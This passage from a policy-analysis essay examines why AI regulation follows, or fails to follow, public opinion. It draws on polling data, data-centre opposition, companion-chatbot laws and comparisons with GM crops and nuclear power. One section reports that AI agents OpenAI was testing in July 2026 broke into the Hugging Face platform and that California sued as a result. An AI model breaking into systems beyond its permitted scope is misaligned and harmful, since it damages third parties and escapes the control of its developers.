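European polls on AI use different questions but also find broad support for control. In a Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 people in April and May 2024, 84 per cent agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. In the same survey, 62 per cent viewed robots and AI at work positively, so many respondents wanted careful management of a technology they liked.

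The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain in late 2024. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years before. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, and Britain had no equivalent. Survey questions in Britain and the EU differed, so the results don't show which public wanted rules more. But the support of a large majority in Britain was not enough to produce a similar law.

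The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so public alarm about chatbots cannot have prompted it. In 2019 a majority of Europeans already thought AI needed public policy, but officials chose the subject, the timing and the approach, much as they had with the GMO directive in 1990.

Regional differences in public opinion explain little about which American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. In the USC survey, 80 per cent of people in the West said the government was doing too little about AI, compared with 77 per cent in the Northeast, 75 per cent in the Midwest and 73 per cent in the South. The three states whose legislatures have passed such laws are all outside the South, but the South's figure is only two to seven points lower than those of the other regions. Democratic control of all three legislatures is a better explanation. Public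 opinion may still play a part through the choice of legislators, because Democrats want regulation more than Republicans do.

### Why broad support changes so little

Political scientists distinguish the public's position on an issue from the issue's salience, meaning how important people consider it compared with other political issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI. They argue that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions decide the policy, so even strong public support for regulation has little effect. The researchers work mostly for advocacy organisations and want to raise AI's salience, but the general argument is well established.

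Suppose that 66 per cent of voters want more regulation and 12 per cent want less, as in Navigator's poll. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of those who want more would change their vote over the issue, compared with 20 per cent of those who want less, perhaps because they work in the industry. A candidate who promises regulation then gains 66 × 0.02, or about 1.3 per cent of all voters, while a candidate who opposes it gains 12 × 0.20, or 2.4 per cent. In this example, opposing regulation wins more votes even without company donations.

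The advantage is easily lost, though. If just 4 per cent of the people who want more regulation would base their vote on it, those voters make up 2.6 per cent of the electorate, and the candidate would do better to change sides.

The United States often fails to adopt policies that most people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes with what the federal government did. When about 80 per cent of Americans favoured a change, they got it within four years only 43 per cent of the time. Other scholars dispute the study's best-known conclusion, that rich people and business groups have far more influence than average citizens, but that does not affect this figure. At the state level, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) found that policy on 39 issues matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on salient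 issues. The lack of a federal AI law despite similar public support is therefore normal, and does not need to be explained by how people feel about AI.

Low public attention also helps keep strict laws in place. In a 2019 survey for EFSA, Europeans could name up to five food safety topics that concerned them most, and 27 per cent named GM ingredients, well behind antibiotic residues in meat and pesticide residues. Europe still kept its rules on transgenic crops. When most people pay little attention to an issue, the existing law usually stays in force, in both Europe and America.

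#### Where AI ranks

How important AI seems depends on whether pollsters ask about it alone or alongside other problems. In May 2026, 40 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent said it was very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

In August, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults to name the most important problem facing the country. The economy came first, with 22 per cent. AI was not among the categories, and 7 per cent of answers fell under "other", so at most 7 per cent of respondents named AI, unless some of those who did were counted under a related subject such as jobs. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for an organisation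 founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety, so the organisation had reason to want AI to rank higher.

AI did become a higher priority for the public during 2026. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI was 7 per cent in December 2025, 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. This put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and healthcare (41 per cent). People who include AI in their five issues may still base their vote on another one, such as inflation.

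Europeans seem to rank AI low too, although the evidence is older. Trippenbach and colleagues' earlier survey, conducted in June 2025, covered about 2,000 people in each of Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change and unemployment. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least.

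Neither American party yet has a clear reason to lead on regulating AI. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party was better at handling AI. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center sees "real potential rewards to either party" that can convince the public it has the right approach. That is plausible, but the rewards depend on enough people basing their vote on the issue.

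#### The controls of June 2026

The Annenberg surveys allow a rough test of whether a change in public opinion led to the federal controls on AI. The centre interviewed people in February and March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and again from 16 June, after the executive order and the export-control letter. The share saying the government had done too little rose from 65.4 to 67.9 per cent. Given the margin of error, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have moved. In Navigator's figures, most of the rise in salience came after August.

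American officials therefore imposed their strictest controls on AI so far without a measurable increase in public demand, and before many voters considered the issue a priority. This favours the institutional explanation, but public opinion may still have mattered, because a large majority already wanted more regulation and officials could expect little protest.

Opinion can change quickly when the drawbacks are local. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the same two surveys.

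### How much the polls can show

In their 2025 review *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn that survey results on AI depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that people may understand the term quite differently. Someone who wants the government to regulate AI may be thinking of faked pictures, job losses or a system that escapes control, and a law on frontier models would address only some of these.

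Agreement bias, the tendency of many people to agree with whatever statement they hear, could have inflated the Eurobarometer result on managing AI at work. In an American experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60 per cent of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57 per cent of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If the groups were alike, at least 17 per cent of people would have agreed with both statements. Agreement bias is a much weaker objection to the Annenberg result, because that question gave respondents no statement to agree with and 68 per cent still answered "too little".

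Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 per cent of voters think it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Because the question combines two issues, that figure would include people who care only about jobs.

Most of these polls did not ask people to give anything up, and California's vote on GM labels shows how much support can disappear when voters see what a measure might cost them. The best counterevidence is the December 2025 Fox News poll, in which eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But losing ground to China is abstract for most people, and nobody has asked ChatGPT's users to vote on a direct sacrifice, such as waiting two years for the next model.

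Campaigners choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish, so their polls deserve more suspicion when the results help them. The low rank for AI in the Bores poll is credible because it did not help the campaign. On the main question, advocacy groups and university researchers got similar results. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) also found 68 per cent in favour of regulating AI for public safety in August 2025, so the autumn's news did not create the majority.

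People's opinions about AI also seem to be more than guesses. When Annenberg interviewed the same people again after about four months, their two answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64. Random answers would have produced a correlation near zero.

### What would settle the question

The strongest new support for the psychological explanations would be evidence that, among places with similar institutions, those with more fearful publics pass stricter laws. If American states where more people dread AI passed stricter laws regardless of which party was in power, or if states relaxed those laws as people grew used to the technology, there would be reason to give public feeling more weight than the present record supports. Researchers would need polls taken before the laws passed and large enough to compare individual states.

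If the institutional explanation is right, laws should change after a scandal, an election or a new voting rule even when public opinion stays level, and places with the same opinions should have different laws depending on who can block a decision. American crop rules, British AI policy and the June 2026 controls all fit this pattern to some extent.

If a federal AI law followed a disaster, it would be hard to tell whether fear or salience had produced it, since the disaster would raise both. A comparison between technologies would be more useful. If two technologies caused incidents of similar size under the same government, and only the one that people already feared or thought immoral met strict new rules, that would show that prior attitudes matter as well as the event.

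## What each explanation predicts for AI regulation

Each explanation implies a forecast about AI, and the events of 2026 already test some of them. These tests are fairly weak because nobody wrote the forecasts down in advance, and supporters of a theory can usually find a version of it that fits what happened. Each forecast therefore needs a specified result that would count against it.

### After a near miss

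If dread drives regulation, governments are likely to tighten the rules on AI after a disaster, or after a near miss that lets people picture one. This prediction is wrong if such an incident frightens the public but legislators do nothing for several years.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI seemed to have lost control of its software, and loss of control is one of the qualities that make people dread a hazard. But nobody died, and most people saw no effect on their lives.

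Attention to AI rose after the break-in. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among their five priorities nearly doubled between August and early October. But the midterm election campaign was under way, and data centres were one of its subjects, so the break-in may explain little of the rise. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to the break-in. The strictest federal controls, on Anthropic's models, came in June, before the break-in.

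The lawsuit isn't precautionary either. California has to prove its case about something that already happened, and filing a suit does not by itself stop OpenAI from releasing models. A settlement could be precautionary if OpenAI agreed to get outside approval before running similar tests. The break-in would then have led to a kind of advance authorisation without a new statute.

It is too early to call the dread forecast wrong. In Europe, the five governments blocked new GM crops 39 months after the BSE announcement. If the Hugging Face break-in takes as long to affect regulation, its effects could come as late as October 2029.

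The prediction from unfamiliarity has been less accurate so far. If people fear AI because it is new, their fear should fade as they use it more. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cites YouGov polls in which negative views of AI rose from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years, even as chatbots came into everyday use. Worldwide, however, the share of people expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. Familiarity may therefore be reducing fear in some countries, but not in the United States.

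A defender could reply that Americans never get used to AI because it keeps changing. That may be true, but if the forecast allows for it, almost no outcome could prove the forecast wrong.

### Companions, imitations and implants

If people object to AI mainly where it seems unnatural, we would expect legislators to ban AI companions, AI that imitates real people and AI joined to the body before they limit the training of models. We would also expect the bans to cover adults, and legislators to support them regardless of evidence of safety.

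Laws on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, have come quickly. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Both states allow these chatbots but require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder, at least every three hours, that the companion is not human. California requires such reminders for users the company knows are minors, along with reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from them. People harmed by a violation can sue.

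Governor Newsom signed California's law in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The vetoed bill would have let children use companion chatbots only if the products were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. That comes close to making developers prove a product is safe before children can use it. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors.

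The order of events does not support the naturalness explanation. California's companion law took effect on the same day as SB 53, its law on frontier developers, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models had already applied for five months. The companion laws also followed a series of lawsuits by parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. Those deaths were triggering events directly connected to the product, and they explain why legislators concentrated on self-harm and minors. A belief that loving a machine is unnatural would not explain why the laws still allow adults to do it.

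Some proposals fit the forecast better. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy in August 2025, although human therapists had an obvious interest in that law. An Ohio bill from the same year would ban people from marrying AI systems. That bill is hard to justify as a way to prevent physical danger, so it is probably the clearest case of legislators acting on concerns about naturalness.

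Rules on imitation mostly depend on consent. Tennessee has let people sue over unauthorised copies of their voices since 2024, and the EU's new ban on AI-made sexual images applies when the person shown has not agreed. Someone who thought the imitation itself was wrong would object even with permission. American regulation of AI joined to bodies is precautionary, but it is much older than the current worry about AI. Companies need permission from the FDA to test brain implants in people, as they do for other high-risk medical devices, and the agency has allowed several trials.

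### Protest against data centres

Campaigners against GM crops had test fields to attack, and opponents of AI have a similar target in data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Each needs land, a lot of electricity and usually water, and its neighbours know where it is.

In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent were strongly opposed. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* compares this with the 53 per cent who opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 per cent since Gallup first asked in 2001.

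The dread view does not easily explain this, because nuclear accidents were at the far end of Slovic's dread scale. The reasons opponents gave suggest a different explanation. Half mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy, about a fifth mentioned the effect on local life, and only a minority mentioned worries about AI itself. A nuclear plant supplies electricity, while a data centre uses it and may raise the neighbours' bills. Gaskell's argument about GM food, that people reject even a small risk when they see no benefit, seems to apply here. Supporters of a local data centre mostly gave economic reasons, with 55 per cent mentioning jobs.

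#### How much the protests have stopped

Several organisations count the data centre projects affected by local opposition, and their figures differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes delays as well as cancellations. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's count for the second quarter. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives figures from another tracker, Relae, and Heatmap News gives its own in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

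| Count | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Projects blocked or delayed | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Projects blocked or delayed | 45, worth $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Projects stopped | 16, worth $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Investment cancelled | About $130 billion |
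| Heatmap | January to September | Investment cancelled | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Heatmap used public records and financial information, and thinks its own total is too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. It sells this information, so it has some interest in the trend looking important.

It is misleading to compare the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. A cancelled project's budget would have been spread over several years, and a developer turned away by one county may build in the next.

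Local bans have spread even faster than cancellations. By October 2026 nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). But a ban doesn't affect projects that already have permits. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project and found that about 21 gigawatts of capacity was planned in places with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares this with the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027.

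The delayed capacity is therefore 11 per cent of what companies planned in those places and 6 per cent of next year's total. SemiAnalysis looked at moratoriums and not every project that a council had refused, and it left out a pause ordered by the Texas environmental regulator, so its result is compatible with many cancellations. Companies were also building at a record rate in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main American markets was vacant, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026).

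#### Who can refuse

The institutional explanation fits data centres well. Developers need permits to build, so a town council can stop a project by a simple majority, and opponents don't need to persuade Congress. In the third quarter, local governments refused seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

The Memphis council rejected an 18-month moratorium on data centers in a 6–6 tie, then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November 2026, although nobody had applied to build one. This was precaution in the strict sense, because the council acted before anyone had shown harm. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found local and state governments from Alaska to Florida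 doing the same.

New York has treated frontier AI models and data centres differently. In December 2025 Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on frontier AI only after legislators agreed to weaken it. On 14 July 2026 she issued an executive order that made New York the first state to halt permits for new large data centres, for one year (Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause*). According to ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies, the order covers centres that would use at least 50 megawatts and requires officials to study their environmental effects during the pause. Hochul could act alone because a data centre needs an environmental permit from her administration, whereas releasing a model requires no permit that she could withhold.

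Voters have been stricter still. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). California's 2012 ballot measure on GM labels failed after the food industry warned of higher prices, whereas in the data-centre campaigns higher prices were an argument for the restrictions.

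The power to refuse data centres has limits. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began within weeks (Fortune, 2026). In August, state leaders were still hesitant to follow New York (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*), perhaps because a governor answers for jobs and tax revenue across the state, while the noise and water use are local.

Data centres are also a problem for the part of the institutional account that concerns triggering events. Opposition to GM crops in Europe grew after a few dramatic events, but no single scandal seems to have turned Americans against data centres; construction and rising electricity bills were enough. A triggering event may matter less when people can see what they object to near their homes.

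### If the parties divide

Kahan's theory of worldviews predicts deadlock if opinion on AI becomes a sign of party loyalty. That prediction would be wrong if the parties moved far apart on AI and Congress still passed lasting rules.

Republicans and Democrats had not moved far apart on AI in 2026. In an Economist/YouGov poll that Axios cites, 68 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. Gallup found that a majority of each party opposed a local data centre, though 56 per cent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 per cent of Republicans. State legislators of both parties proposed moratoriums on data centres, and Data Center Watch counted such bills in 14 states by the end of March. In Maine, one more vote in the House would have produced a statewide ban.

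Congress has been deadlocked on AI anyway. A deadlock in 2027 would therefore tell us little about worldviews unless the parties had divided first.

The midterm results could start that division. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats who had called for a pause on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Maine. If voters come to see opposition to data centres as a Democratic cause, Republicans may begin to defend them. Ruddock admits that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. She also argues that groups linked to Leading the Future, the industry's election fund, spent millions with little effect, so spending has not decided the issue either.

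The institutional view predicts that security agencies will tighten control of AI before Congress does, because officials who can act without a legislature avoid legislative deadlock. The export-control letter of June 2026 fits this prediction. The prediction would fail if Congress passed a licensing law while those agencies did not act, or if a court ruled that export powers do not cover a model's release and officials then gave up.

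### Will AI follow nuclear power and GM crops?

Some supporters of AI fear that public hostility will stop its progress. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* makes this argument most fully. It claims that the protests of the 1970s "effectively destroyed" civilian nuclear power in America, that opposition to genetic engineering slowed useful innovation in farming, and that opposition could do the same to AI because ordinary people see so few of its benefits. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that governments might restrict or prohibit AI if people thought it too disruptive, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*, but a prospectus lists almost every conceivable danger, partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

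The history of nuclear power complicates the argument. American utilities cancelled nearly half the reactors they ordered, but many of those cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. Protesters and regulators added delays, which raised costs further. France had protesters too, but local opponents had little power to stop the state-owned utility, which built dozens of reactors.

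GM crops stagnated in Europe but not in the Americas. If AI followed the same pattern, it would most likely advance in some countries and be scarce or expensive in others.

The opposite claim is that AI attracts too much investment and matters too much to armies for any government to hold it back. AI does attract far more investment than GM crops, and Axios found that investors were still putting money in despite the protests.

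Utilities abandoned half-built reactors in the 1980s despite the money they had already spent. Large investments can even make an industry fragile, because a company with heavy debts can't afford a two-year delay. Nuclear technology's military value protected only its military uses. The US Navy kept building nuclear submarines during the decades when utilities ordered no reactors that they later finished. By analogy, a government that thinks AI decisive in war would keep developing it, but might also keep the strongest models for itself. The controls of June 2026 were a small step in that direction. Military value therefore makes a general halt unlikely but doesn't guarantee public access.

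AI is also easier to move than either precedent. A reactor has to be near its customers and maize needs the right climate, but a model trained in Texas can answer questions in Ohio. Local bans can make computing power scarcer and more expensive, but a halt would require many governments to impose bans at the same time. Stagnation would become the better forecast only if new construction fell nationally, as reactor orders did, and so far it has risen.

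### How long precaution lasts

Europe's new regulation on gene-edited plants gives a rough idea of how slowly strict rules loosen. The easier rules will arrive almost ten years after the court ruling that put these plants under the GMO law, and transgenic crops still need full approval.

Legislators eased the rules for plants without foreign genes, which people tend to find more natural than transgenic crops. If precaution faded as people got used to a technology, the rules for transgenic crops should have been eased first, since Europeans have known about them longest. Plant breeders and many scientists had also campaigned for the exemption, so the naturalness and institutional explanations both fit, and neither suggests that strict rules loosen with time alone.

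Most of the American restrictions on AI have an expiry date or depend on one official. New York's pause lasts a year. The council of Edmond, Oklahoma, has halted data-centre applications until 30 June 2027. The controls on Anthropic's models ended within weeks. Europe's GMO law, by contrast, stays in force until a majority changes it, so the American measures are likely to disappear much sooner.

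An expiry date doesn't always end a restriction, though. Edmond's current pause extends an earlier one, and Congress has renewed its one-year condition on embryo editing every year since 2015. Temporary rules can last when politicians lose nothing by renewing them. Renewal was easy for embryo editing because few patients were waiting for it. It will be harder for data centres if jobs and tax revenue go to the next county, and harder still for a model that millions of people already use.

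### What to watch

| Indicator | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A deadly AI accident leads to an approval requirement, while a comparable failure of ordinary software does not | Dread matters in addition to the event itself |
| Americans who use AI regularly come to want lighter rules than they did before | Familiarity reduces the demand for precaution |
| A legislature bans romantic AI companions for adults, however safe they are | A sense of the unnatural can produce law |
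| The parties move far apart on AI, and bills with sponsors from both disappear | Worldviews have begun to shape AI policy |
| California's lawsuit ends with outside approval of OpenAI's tests | The July break-in worked as a trigger, though slowly |
| New York renews its pause in July 2027 after finishing its study | Temporary precaution is becoming permanent |
| National data-centre construction falls while demand for AI keeps rising | Local refusals are slowing AI and not just moving it |
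| Congress requires licences for models without a disaster or pressure from security agencies | The institutional explanation is missing something important |
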